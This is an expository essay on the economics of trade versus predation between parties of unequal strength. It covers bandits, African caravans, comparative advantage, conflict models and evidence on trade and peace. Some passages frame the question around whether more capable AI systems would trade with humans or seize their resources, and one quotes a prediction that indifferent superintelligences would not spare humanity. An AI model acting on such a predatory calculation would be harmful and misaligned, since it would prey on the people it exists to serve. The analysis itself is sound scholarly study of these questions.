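# Trade and predation between agents of unequal capability: when cooperation holds and when it breaks down

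## The choice a stronger party faces

Trade and predation are two ways for one party to get what another has. In trade, both sides consent and each expects to gain. Predation means taking another party's goods, labour, land or body by force or threat, without agreed payment. The choice between them matters most where no court, police force or other authority has power over the parties. States are in this position with one another, as were armed caravans and the villages they visited, and colonial settlers and the people whose land they wanted. Some recent writers ask whether AI systems, which may come to surpass humans in capability, would trade with them or prey on them.

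Economists have long distinguished trade from predation but have mostly studied trade. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that a self-interested agent can act with the consent of the people affected, which he called contract, or without it, which he called war. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that economists then built their models on contract and assumed that enforcing property rights costs nothing. A smaller literature drops that assumption. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as a system whose participants can seize and defend resources "without regulation from above". Under anarchy, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it only because breaking it would leave that party worse off.

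### Trade, leave alone, rule or seize

Caravans of middlemen in west central Africa faced the choice in a fairly pure form in the late nineteenth century. They travelled inland from the Angolan coast, typically 70 or 80 strong, to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns to the interior, most villages there had no defences, and a caravan that robbed one could retreat to the coast. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, gives the caravan three options: stay at home, visit a village and trade, or visit and plunder. If the village has built up a surplus, plunder pays the caravan best and staying home pays worst. If the village has produced only enough to live on, the loot does not justify the journey. The villagers can see this coming, so they produce little, the caravan leaves them alone, and both sides end up poorer than trade would have made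 them. (In practice a good deal of trade went on, because villagers found ways to make plunder less attractive.)

A stronger party can also stay and rule. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, distinguishes the roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, from the stationary bandit, who holds a territory and takes a regular share. His example is the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who in the 1920s taxed his subjects heavily but also suppressed roving bandits. Most people in his domain seem to have preferred him to the bandits. People who expect to lose everything produce almost nothing, while people who keep part of what they make produce more, so a ruler who takes a share can collect more than one who takes everything. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who waters his cattle rather than a wolf that preys on elk. The subjects are better off than under anarchy,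 though the ruler still raises taxes until a further increase would reduce his own revenue.

The power to fight and the power to produce do not always go together. The caravans could overpower the villages but depended on them for ivory and rubber. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, shows how the less productive side can even have the advantage in fighting. In his basic model, two countries each divide their resources between guns and butter. The country that is worse at making butter gives up less of it for each gun, so it arms more heavily and ends up with the larger share of the total. He points to the repeated conquest of settled, productive states by peoples from the Central Asian steppe, but warns that the result does not hold in every version of the model. From here on, "the stronger party" means the one with the advantage in fighting. Each side's productivity affects what they can gain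 by trading.

Whether a stronger party trades or takes depends as much on what the weaker party has as on the difference in strength. Some of what the weaker party can offer is output, which it makes only while alive and able to work. The rest is assets that others can use without it, such as land, energy, minerals and ivory already in the storehouse. Killing or driving off the weaker party ends the output but leaves the assets intact. A caravan waiting for villagers to gather rubber needed them, in Leeson's phrase, "alive and well". Oil can be extracted without the people who held it before. Skaperdas and Vaidya report that, according to Francesco Caselli and colleagues, when only one of two countries has oil and the oil lies very near the border, conflict is three times as likely as when neither has any.

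A party valued for its output is less likely to be killed, but a stronger party may still take that output by force through slavery or tribute. The resources needed for control limit both practices. Olson notes that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to keep slaves, since a captive could not produce enough above subsistence to make guarding worthwhile. With farming, captives could produce enough to change this.

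### Equilibrium and repeated play

Each party's best choice in these situations depends on what the other will do, and the standard tool for analyzing them is game theory. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither party could do better by changing only its own. The village that produces little and the caravan that stays home are in equilibrium, which shows that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

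The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the Rand Corporation in 1950. In the usual story, two suspects decide whether to confess, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version about exchange. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it, without knowing what the other has decided. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. The first number in each cell is Bill's payoff, and the second is Rose's.

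| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Rose does, Bill gets 1 more by keeping his cap, and the same is true for Rose. So the only equilibrium is for both to keep what they have, which leaves each with 1 instead of the 2 each would get from an exchange. Any market has to overcome or avoid this problem.

Peace can also break down without a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, point out that Thomas Hobbes thought most people in a state of nature would prefer peace if they could be sure that others would keep it. They attack out of fear, because they cannot tell the peaceful from the aggressive. A large difference in strength is another reason the prisoner's dilemma may not apply. The dilemma requires both parties to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual hostility, though their payoffs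 need not be equal. A party strong enough to win with few losses may prefer mutual hostility, in which case it faces no dilemma and does better by fighting.

When the dilemma is real, repetition can solve it. If Bill and Rose expect to trade every week, each can threaten to stop the first time the other cheats. Whether the threat works depends on how much they value future gains. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a gain one period later is worth today. At 0.9, a gain of 10 one period later is worth 9 now. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the relationship continues for another round. In the cap game, a cheater gains one extra unit immediately but loses one unit in every later round, so honest exchange can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 1/2.

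People respond to this incentive, but less consistently than the theory might suggest. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data on 2,415 experimental subjects who played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them repeated with a known chance of continuing. By their seventh game, 49% of subjects opened by cooperating where the payoffs and the continuation chance made cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 14% where they did not. Part of the reason that about half still defected in the first case seems to be the loss that a lone cooperator suffers. This loss doesn't affect the theoretical threshold for cooperation, but subjects cooperated less when it was larger. A party that cooperates with a much stronger partner may lose everything it has if the partner defects.

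Repeated exchange depends on the threat to stop trading. Leeson observes that this threat fails when the stronger side can travel and the weaker side cannot. Villagers may refuse to deal with a caravan that robbed them last year, but their refusal does not stop it from robbing them again. The stronger party will then hold back only if it expects to gain more from trade than from force.

### Comparing trade with seizure

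The general idea is common in the economics of conflict. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, for instance, starts from the assumption that groups negotiate or raid according to which they expect to bring the greater net benefit. A simple version is that trade is stable for the stronger party when

g/(1 − d) ≥ pS − C

The left side is the value of continued trade, where g is the stronger party's gain from trade in each period and d is its discount factor. Gains of g now, dg next period, d²g the period after, and so on forever add up to g/(1 − d). The right side is the value of an attack, which Baliga and Sjöström describe as a costly lottery. Here p is the chance of winning, S is the value of what the winner can seize, including its future yield, and C is the cost of fighting. Leaving the weaker party alone has a value of zero, and is the best choice when trade offers nothing and the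 cost of fighting exceeds the expected winnings.

Suppose g is 10 and d is 0.9, so that trade is worth 100. If the stronger party would win nine times in ten (p = 0.9), could seize 150 (S = 150) and would spend 50 on the fight, seizure is worth 135 − 50 = 85, and trade holds. If a new weapon cuts the cost of fighting to 20, seizure is worth 115 and trade fails, although the weaker party is as useful a partner as before. If the cost stays at 50 but the discovery of minerals under the weaker party's land raises S to 250, seizure is worth 175. The gain per period would then have to rise from 10 to 17.5 for trade alone to keep the peace.

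The gain from ruling and taxing goes on the right-hand side. A conqueror who expects to collect 15 a period after the costs of government has a prize of 15/(1 − 0.9) = 150, the same S as in the first case. A higher discount factor favours trade if S is a stock that the winner uses up at once, because it raises only the left side, but it raises both sides if S is a stream of future income. With d at 0.95, trade is worth 200, but the taxable territory is worth 300 and seizure comes to 270 − 50 = 220, so the more patient party attacks.

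Skaperdas reaches the same result in a two-period example with equal sides. Each side gets 30 a period from a settlement and an expected 20 from fighting now, so peace is better in the short run. But the winner of a war eliminates its rival, keeps the whole output of 100 in the second period and no longer has to arm. Both sides therefore do better by fighting once the discount factor passes 1/2. Impatience can also lead to predation. Olson's ruler who expects a short reign confiscates any asset that would yield less in taxes over the reign than it is worth today.

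The comparison is crude because it treats g as fixed and ignores risk. A weaker party under threat can offer better terms, and because fighting is wasteful, there will often be a bargaining range, a set of divisions that both sides prefer to war. A party that is risk-averse when the stakes are large will also value an attack at less than pS − C, which favours trade.

Even so, the four terms help show where the main views differ. Those who think gains from trade are enough emphasize g. They often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a party can be worth trading with even if it is worse at making everything. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) discusses the common remark that advanced AI would no more trade with humans than humans do with ants. She considers the thought behind it, "Why negotiate when you can steal?", broadly wrong.

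The view that trade needs a balance of force starts from p and the damage that the weaker party can do in its own defence. Others treat S as decisive, because if the stronger party wants land, energy or materials, the weaker party's usefulness as a worker hardly matters. The remaining view, that boundaries can replace force, depends mainly on C, since a coalition or court that punishes trespass makes seizure less worthwhile even when the victim is weak. Clear boundaries may also make bargaining easier. The American Conservative, summarising work by Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney on land disputes between white settlers and Native Americans, reports that violence was more likely when fighting was cheaper, and negotiation was more likely when other tribes recognised a tribe's land rights.

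None of the four terms represents moral concern for the weaker party, which can restrain the stronger one even when seizure would gain it more than trade. The conclusions may therefore not apply to a stronger party that has such concern. *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, an essay on artificial superintelligences, makes its bleak prediction for systems that "don't care about you". Concern could be included as a further term subtracted from the value of seizure. If the weaker party would lose 100 by being robbed and the stronger party weighs that loss a fifth as heavily as its own, the value of seizure drops by 20. The attack that was worth 115 after the fall in fighting costs is then worth 95, and trade is again the better choice.

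Motives outside the formula can also push the other way. Skaperdas concedes that models of this kind do not yet properly account for ideology and legitimacy. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions Olson's argument on similar grounds: the argument treats the settled bandit as something close to a profit-maximiser, but the settled bandits of the twentieth century included Stalin and Mao.

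## The view that gains from trade are enough

On this view, a stronger party that understands its own interests will usually trade, however weak its partner is. The weaker party can nearly always do some task while giving up less than the stronger party would to do it. Much of what the weaker party offers is work, which a raider cannot carry off, and an attack would put all future exchange at risk. In the formula, g is large and lasting enough to outweigh pS − C. Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that nations that trade come to depend on each other and so keep the peace, and Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state from 1933 to 1944, thought lasting peace was inseparable from free trade.

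### Comparative advantage

The view's economic basis is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Critics of the view accept the arithmetic, and one of the clearest examples comes from an essay opposing it. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia makes both faster.

| Hours of labour | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, alone | 30 of each, with trade |
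|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| **Sylvania** | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Working alone, Freedonia spends 18 hours making 30 hot dogs and 8 hours making 30 buns, while Sylvania spends 30 hours on the same number of hot dogs and 20 on the buns. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. They swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each still ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, but Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania has saved five.

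The saving comes from a difference in opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog. Sylvania is slower at making hot dogs, but it gives up only 1.5 buns for each one. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off than they would be working alone, and the example uses 2.

The gains from trade depend only on these ratios. If Freedonia became a hundred times faster at making both foods, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it made, and trade on the same terms would still save Sylvania five hours. A wider productivity gap therefore removes the gains from trade only if it also makes the two countries' opportunity costs equal.

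A more capable party may even have more reason to delegate. Freedonia gives up 3.75 buns for every hour it spends on hot dogs, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary is still better off hiring one, because typing takes time away from surgery. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein rely on such gains when they argue for giving AI systems contract and property rights.

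The argument about delegation assumes that the capable party's time is scarce. Sceptics point out that a company can run more copies of an AI system whenever it has more chips. If an extra copy costs less than a human worker needs to live on, the system gives up little by doing the work itself.

The stronger party's gain also does not grow with its abilities. If Freedonia became a hundred times faster, trading would save it 36 seconds instead of an hour. It could still make 3.75 buns in the time saved, but they would be a hundredth as large a share of its output. Any fixed cost of dealing with the Sylvanians, such as translating or checking the goods, could easily exceed the gain.

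### Grace's argument about ants

Grace applies similar reasoning to a gap far wider than that between any two countries. She thinks people who say humans don't trade with ants treat trade as a swap of fixed objects, when much of its value comes from one party doing something the other wants done.

Ants could do useful work for humans, such as cleaning pipes, crevices and the outsides of tall buildings, digging tunnels, carrying glue to cracks, and checking inside walls for smoke. They could also drive other insects off crops, as people have used them to do since about the year 400. Humans cannot get much of this work by force, and killing the ants would gain them at most some dirt and a few crumbs.

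Hiring ants to clean would be cheap. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. From the speed at which meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony could move 70 g of food a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People can't tell a colony what they want or offer something in return. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, and the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. Both sides would benefit from even a simple deal in which the ants leave the kitchen and the householder puts a plate of honey in the garden instead of laying poison. AI systems can talk to humans, so she concludes that the main obstacle to trade with ants would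 not arise between humans and AI.

Others have made the same case with mosquitoes. If mosquitoes could make agreements, people could give them stored animal blood in return for not biting, which might cost less than exterminating them. But extermination is a one-time expense, while the blood would cost money every year.

Many replies to Grace concern animals that humans can communicate with. Dogs understand commands and rewards, yet humans own them and do not bargain with them. Over thousands of years, people bred wolves into animals that were easier to manage. Beekeepers take honey and leave cheap syrup in its place. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, yet they forced them to work. Communication makes trade possible, but it also makes it easier to give orders, and a stronger party can choose between the two.

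Some readers doubted that communication was the real obstacle to trade. To clean a cafeteria on request, an ant colony would have to plan the work, judge when the floor was clean and find the bin after someone had moved it. Ants don't understand enough to do this, and humans might not understand enough to do whatever a far more capable system wanted from them. Grace answers that a useful deal needs few shared concepts. Her example is telling the ants that they won't be killed if they go elsewhere. That would work, but it is closer to a threat than a trade, since the ants give up the house and get only their lives, which they would have kept if humans had left them alone.

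The strongest objection is that trade lasts only while the weaker party can do the job more cheaply than any machine the stronger party could build for it. Ants might pass this test today, because humans cannot yet make reliable robots of that size. Humans might not pass it against an AI system that could design better machines. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, but adds that this need not happen as soon as they become very powerful, and that humans might keep niche uses for a while. Her argument therefore supports trade during a transition of unknown length.

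### Evidence from Indian ports

Some of the best evidence that gains from trade restrain violence comes from the medieval ports of South Asia. Muslims dominated shipping across the Indian Ocean from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The pilgrimage to Mecca created a vast market there that non-Muslims could not enter, so Hindus in the ports relied on Muslim traders to reach it. These traders were often the weaker side. A Muslim cleric writing in 1528 estimated that Muslims made up less than a tenth of the population in the ports of the Malabar coast, where Hindu rulers had their own troops. He linked the good treatment of Muslims to the trade they brought.

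Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, compared 59 towns that had been medieval ports with 476 other towns. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10% of the old ports had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot, compared with about 40% of the other towns. After adjusting for geography and political history, Jha estimates that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns. The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed, conditions usually associated with more violence.

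Jha used the shape of the old coastline to test whether Muslim traders had simply chosen towns where people were already tolerant. Medieval ships needed shelter from monsoon storms, and 81% of the ports lay near natural inlets, which are unlikely to have made people more peaceful on their own. Towns that became ports because of these inlets show a similar reduction in violence, as do ports that later silted up and lost their shipping.

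By 1850 Europeans had long since broken the Muslim hold on the ocean trade, so the gains from that trade cannot have kept people from rioting. Jha attributes the lasting effect to institutions that grew up around the trade, including inter-religious associations, joint ventures, and customs that kept the two groups in different occupations.

Trade did not have this effect everywhere. In Jha's account, one group must provide a valuable service that the other can neither seize nor copy, and the two groups must have a peaceful way to share the gains. The pilgrimage network met the first condition because it was intangible and too large to reproduce. It met the second because any Muslim could enter the trade, and competition kept prices down. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy Muslim networks one stage at a time, were more prone to riots. Elsewhere, successful trading minorities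 such as the Chinese in Indonesia became targets of violence. These conditions seriously limit the view that gains from trade are enough, because a stronger party can often seize or copy what the weaker one provides.

### Evidence from Israeli investors

Exposure to markets may also change people's beliefs about the cost of conflict. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters, before the 2015 Israeli election, to a control group or to a group given $50 or $100 in financial assets that recipients could trade for up to seven weeks. About 400 people received Israeli stocks, about 400 received Palestinian stocks and about 200 received vouchers for an index fund, according to The Monkey Cage's *If you want Israelis to favor peace negotiations, let them trade stocks* (2018).

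In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks, and 25% for left-wing parties, which supported them. Being assigned to the asset group lowered the right-wing vote by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the left-wing vote by 4 to 6. The effect was at least as strong among people who had to give up their assets before election day, so voters were not just protecting their investments. Differences in voting intentions remained a year later.

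The experiment measured votes and attitudes, not violence. Israeli stocks had about the same overall effect as Palestinian ones, so the change did not depend on a stake in the other side's economy. Participants seem to have raised their estimate of what the conflict was costing Israel. In the formula, this corresponds more to a higher C than to a higher g.

### Evidence from trade and war between states

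The record among states is more mixed. World trade grew rapidly in the late nineteenth century, but the same period saw many military conflicts and ended in the First World War. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) explains this with a model in which each government knows more than its rival about how it would fare in a war. Each may exaggerate its prospects to win concessions, so negotiations sometimes fail. Countries that trade heavily with each other have more to lose from war and are more likely to settle. Heavy trade with third countries makes two countries less dependent on each other, so they lose less if they fight.

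They tested this on military conflicts between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, counting displays of force as well as actual fighting. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, they estimated a 4.46% probability of conflict in 2000. If trade between the two countries had stayed at its 1970 level, the probability would have been 4.81%. If their trade with the rest of the world had stayed at its 1970 level, it would have been 3.41%. Both kinds of trade grew, and together they raised the estimated probability from 3.67% to 4.46%, or by about a fifth. The effects were much smaller for countries further apart.

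Reverse causation makes such results hard to interpret. War interrupts trade, and merchants may avoid places where they expect war, so peaceful countries would trade more with each other even if trade did nothing for peace. Martin and colleagues used trade figures from four years earlier, controlled for past conflicts and alliances, and separately analyzed variation in trade that conflict was unlikely to have caused. They report that, overall, trade between two countries still made conflict between them less likely, and trade with third countries still made it more likely. When they looked only at changes within each pair of countries over time, the effect of trade with third countries remained statistically significant, but the effect of trade between the two did not, which they attribute to errors in the trade data for countries in conflict.

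Other researchers disagree about both effects. Katherine Barbieri found that countries that traded more with each other fought more. Martin and colleagues object that her analysis leaves out distance, even though neighbours both trade more and fight more. The Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?* reports that openness to world trade promotes peace, the opposite of what Martin and colleagues found. It also finds that trade between two countries promotes peace, especially if they share a border. The effect of trade between two countries has wider support, but it disappeared in the stricter comparison.

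An absence of fighting may also hide coercion. In one version of the analysis by Martin and colleagues, pairs of countries with a larger difference in military spending had slightly less conflict. The weaker country in such a pair may be safe, or it may give in to the stronger one's demands.

### Unequal dependence

A stronger party can use trade to make a weaker one give in. The economist Albert Hirschman examined this in his 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) recalled that the book was about unequal economic relations between countries and how governments could manipulate them. The economist Barry Eichengreen traces the present study of trade as a tool of power to the book's "influence effect". A dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Threatening to cut off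 trade then gives it power over them.

In the hot dog example, if trade stops, Sylvania has to work five more hours and Freedonia only one. Freedonia can therefore threaten to stop trading unless it gets a better price. At 1.6 buns per hot dog, Freedonia's labour falls to 22.75 hours and Sylvania's rises to 48.75. Sylvania still gains from trade, but most of the benefit now goes to Freedonia.

*International Power*, a 2025 working paper by the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang, turns Hirschman's idea into a measure. It compares how much two countries depend on imports from each other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. By this measure, China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Economic size alone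 does not determine who depends on whom. A weaker party can have leverage if it supplies something scarce, at least while the stronger party cannot take that supply by force.

### What comparative advantage leaves open

The main objection to the view is that comparative advantage compares trade only with isolation, while a stronger party may also be able to use force. Suppose Freedonia forces the Sylvanians to make 30 hot dogs for nothing and bakes its own buns. It then works 8 hours instead of the 25 it would work with trade at the original price, so it does better by force if guarding the Sylvanians takes less than 17 hours. At the lowest price Sylvania would accept, 1.5 buns per hot dog, Freedonia would work 22 hours, and force would still be better if guarding took less than 14.

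Forced workers often do poor work and try to escape, and some services depend on goodwill. Defenders of trade can reply with these points, but how well force works has to be established case by case and does not follow from comparative advantage.

The principle does not guarantee a living wage either. Suppose the Sylvanians need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns each week to survive, and can work at most 40 hours. Even at 2.25 buns per hot dog, the highest price Freedonia would pay, they would need to work more than 43 hours. They would starve despite having a comparative advantage in hot dogs and gaining from trade. A party that could feed itself in isolation may also lose that option if the stronger one acquires the land and sunlight it lives on. As happened with horses, a useful worker's labor can become worth less than the cost of its feed.

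Comparative advantage also doesn't ensure a fair share of the gains. It sets a range of prices that both sides prefer to isolation, and bargaining decides where in that range the price falls. The threat of force can push the price outside the range, because the Sylvanians must then compare Freedonia's offer with being robbed. To avoid a raid, they might accept one bun per hot dog and work 60 hours for food they could have made alone in 50.

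## The view that trade needs a balance of force

On this view, if a stronger party can rob a weaker one without risk, the weaker one has little to bargain with, however useful its work is. The stronger party trades because it would lose too much by robbing the weaker one, which is true only when the weaker one can fight back, alone or with allies. The most important terms in the formula are p, the stronger party's chance of winning, and C, the losses from the fight.

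### Hobbes and Hume on equality

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in power. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others in the same danger.

Hobbes thought this equality could lead to conflict. People with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want something that only one can have, they become enemies. But equality also gives each of them a reason to accept terms, because neither can count on winning. He wrote that a man with irresistible power, by contrast, would have had no reason not to rule everyone else as he saw fit.

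David Hume considered the opposite case a century later, in section III of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a rational species living among humans that was so weak in body and mind that it could not resist them or ever make them feel its resentment. Hume thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not owe them justice. They would keep their possessions only by human permission. He thought society requires some degree of equality, and that this relationship would instead be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

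Hume's reason was that rules of justice exist because they are useful. People respect each other's property because each of them is better off when everyone does, but restraint towards creatures that cannot retaliate brings no such benefit. He thought animals could not retaliate against humans. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine the same of Native Americans, and had abandoned the restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them.

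Hume's description allows that the creatures could be excellent workers and have a comparative advantage, but they cannot inflict losses on anyone who robs them. His case is extreme because the creatures are sure to lose a fight and would do no damage while losing it. Most weak parties have some chance of winning, or can at least hurt the winner. Economists have used models of conflict to study what happens to such parties.

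### How fighting effort turns into shares

In these models each party divides its resources between producing and fighting. Let F1 and F2 be the amounts that the two parties put into fighting. In the most common version, party 1's share of whatever they are contesting is

F1^m/(F1^m + F2^m)

and party 2 gets the rest. The exponent m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly an advantage in fighting effort raises a party's share. If party 1 puts in twice as much effort as party 2, it gets 59% when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1 and 94% when m is 4. As m grows without limit, the larger force always takes everything.

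The share can mean a party's chance of winning the whole prize in a war, or the fraction it receives in a settlement that reflects the two sides' strength. A party that is indifferent to risk values the chance and the fraction equally.

Decisiveness depends on weapons, the kind of goods at stake and social customs. Skaperdas suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War made fighting more decisive than it had been with feudal levies. Wittenberg, in *Predatory equilibria*, adds that fighting tends to be less decisive (m is lower) where wealth is hard to store or transport. These claims rest on judgement rather than measurement. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into victories, so any particular value of m is only an illustration.

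### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that when a richer and a poorer side fight over output, the poorer side often narrows the gap. It puts a larger fraction of its resources into fighting because it has little output of its own to lose and could take a lot from the richer side.

In the simplest version of the model, the parties are equally good at producing and contest everything they make. The poorer party then ends up with as much as the richer one. Each spends m/(m + 1) of their average resources on arms, whatever it started with. For example, if one has 60 units, the other has 40, and m is 1, the average is 50 and each spends 25 on arms. That leaves 35 + 15 = 50 units of output, and because their forces are equal, each gets 25.

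This result holds only if the poorer party has enough resources to match the richer one's forces. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, both parties go on producing only if the poorer one has more than m/(m + 2) of the richer one's resources, which is a third when m is 1 and two-thirds when m is 4. The parties must also be indifferent to risk, and neither's work can make the other's more productive. If either of these two conditions fails, the richer party tends to win more. Hirshleifer's conclusion is also conditional, because the richer side gains relative to the poorer one if fighting is decisive enough.

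A less productive party can end up with more than its rival, because it gives up less output for each unit of arms. Suppose two parties have equal resources and m is 1, but one produces four times as much per unit of resources. The more productive one acquires half as many arms as its rival and ends up with a third of the total output. The result applies only while both parties still produce something. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think it helps explain why, for much of history, the people with the highest incomes were kings, lords and knights, who specialised in violence or had power over those who did.

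### A party with 80 units against a party with 20

Decisiveness matters much more when the gap in resources is wider. Suppose the stronger party starts with 80 units of resources and the weaker one with 20. Each unit can produce one unit of output or one unit of fighting effort, and the two parties contest all output.

Take m = 1 first. The weaker party has less than a third of the stronger one's resources, so it produces nothing and puts all 20 units into fighting. If the stronger party spends F on fighting, its income is its share times the output that remains:

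F/(F + 20) × (80 − F)

An extra unit of arms raises the stronger party's share of the output but lowers the output by one unit. Its income is highest where the gain equals the loss, which happens when

20 × (80 − F) = F × (F + 20)

This simplifies to F² + 40F = 1,600, so F is about 24.7. Output is then 80 − 24.7 = 55.3. The stronger party's share is 24.7/44.7, or about 55%, which gives it 30.6 units. The weaker party gets the other 24.7.

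The weaker party has no reason to go back to producing. If it moved one unit from arms to production, total output would rise by one unit, and the weaker party would get about 0.45 of that. But its share of the rest of the output would fall by just over one percentage point, so it would lose nearly 0.7 units.

With m = 4, the weaker party again puts everything into fighting. The condition for the stronger party's best choice becomes

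4 × 20⁴ × (80 − F) = F × (F⁴ + 20⁴)

The solution is about 30.6. Output is 49.4 units, and the stronger party takes 84.5% of it (41.8 units), leaving 7.6 for the weaker party. The table also includes two other values of m.

| Decisiveness (m) | Stronger party's arms | Weaker party's arms | Output | Stronger party's income | Weaker party's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
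| **1** | 24.7 | 20 | 55.3 | 30.6 | 24.7 |
| **1.4** | 28.0 | 20 | 52.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| **4** | 30.6 | 20 | 49.4 | 41.8 | 7.6 |

So a weaker party can avoid a loss when force is indecisive. When m is 1, it ends up with more than the 20 units it could have produced in safety. It breaks even when m is about 1.4, and loses most of what it could have produced when m is 4. The stronger party's share of income exceeds its original 80% only when m is above about 3.2.

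Even when force is decisive (m is 4), the stronger party ends up with about half of the 80 units it could have made if neither side had armed, and both parties would be better off with secure property. When m is 1, only the stronger party would be better off, since the weaker party does better by raiding than it could by working.

These figures include no advantage for the defender, though defenders often have one. Suppose the weaker party would win three times in four if the two forces were equal. When m is 1, its income rises from 24.7 to 31.7 and the stronger party's falls to 18.3. When m is 4, the same advantage raises the weaker party's income only from 7.6 to 9.2.

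The example also leaves out gains from working together, because total output is the sum of what each party makes. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) describes how Hirshleifer's 1991 model includes these gains, using a parameter that rises as two countries become more closely linked by trade. When that parameter is set to a moderate 2 (1 means no gains) and m is 1, the party with 20 units moves just over a quarter of them back into production. Its share of output falls from 45% to 36%, but total output is much larger. These gains therefore give the weaker party a reason to work, but they also leave it less well armed against its partner.

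Laboratory subjects behave more or less as such models predict. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, found that subjects' choices were much closer to the self-interested equilibrium than to full cooperation.

### When anarchy breaks down

The 80 and 20 example covers a single round, but parties that fight over land or other lasting resources carry their gains into the next one. According to Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, such a contest can go on without one side taking over only if decisiveness is low enough and each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

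When force is decisive, a small accidental advantage can end in domination. Suppose two parties always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and the result of each round determines how much land each holds in the next. One of them starts with 10% more land. If the decisiveness parameter m is 0.5, its lead shrinks to about 5% after one round and 2% after two. If m is 2, the lead grows to 21% after one round, 46% after two and 114% after three.

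The second condition can fail in a single round. If the party with 20 units needs 10 to live, it survives when m is 1 but not when m is 4.

Hirshleifer counts gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and miners' fights with claim jumpers in the California gold rush as forms of anarchy. He distinguishes anarchy from chaos because people under anarchy hold and defend particular resources. When anarchy breaks down, the result may be a hierarchy, in which one party rules, or what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, as fish do in the open sea.

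These results treat each side as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts the breakdown point in Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness above 1, but finds that production and fighting can continue beyond it when each side is a group of individuals. Group members share what the group wins even if they did little of the fighting, so each has an incentive to leave the fighting to others. A large power with poor discipline may therefore be less dangerous to its neighbours than its resources suggest.

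### Whether equal strength keeps the peace

So far the models support part of the view, because in them a party that can fight back effectively keeps more. But a balance of force does not guarantee peaceful trade, since balanced parties may spend so much on arms that they have little left to trade, or they may fight anyway.

Two parties with 50 units each spend half their resources on arms when m is 1, and end up with 25 each. When m is 4, they spend four-fifths and end up with 10 each. Their total output is then 20, compared with 49.4 for the parties with 80 and 20. The unequal pair produces more because the weaker party runs out of resources to put into arms, so the stronger one can stop arming sooner. The weaker party ends up with 7.6 units, not much less than the 10 it would have as one of two equals. Wittenberg likewise finds that predation tends to cause the largest losses when the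 parties are fairly evenly matched.

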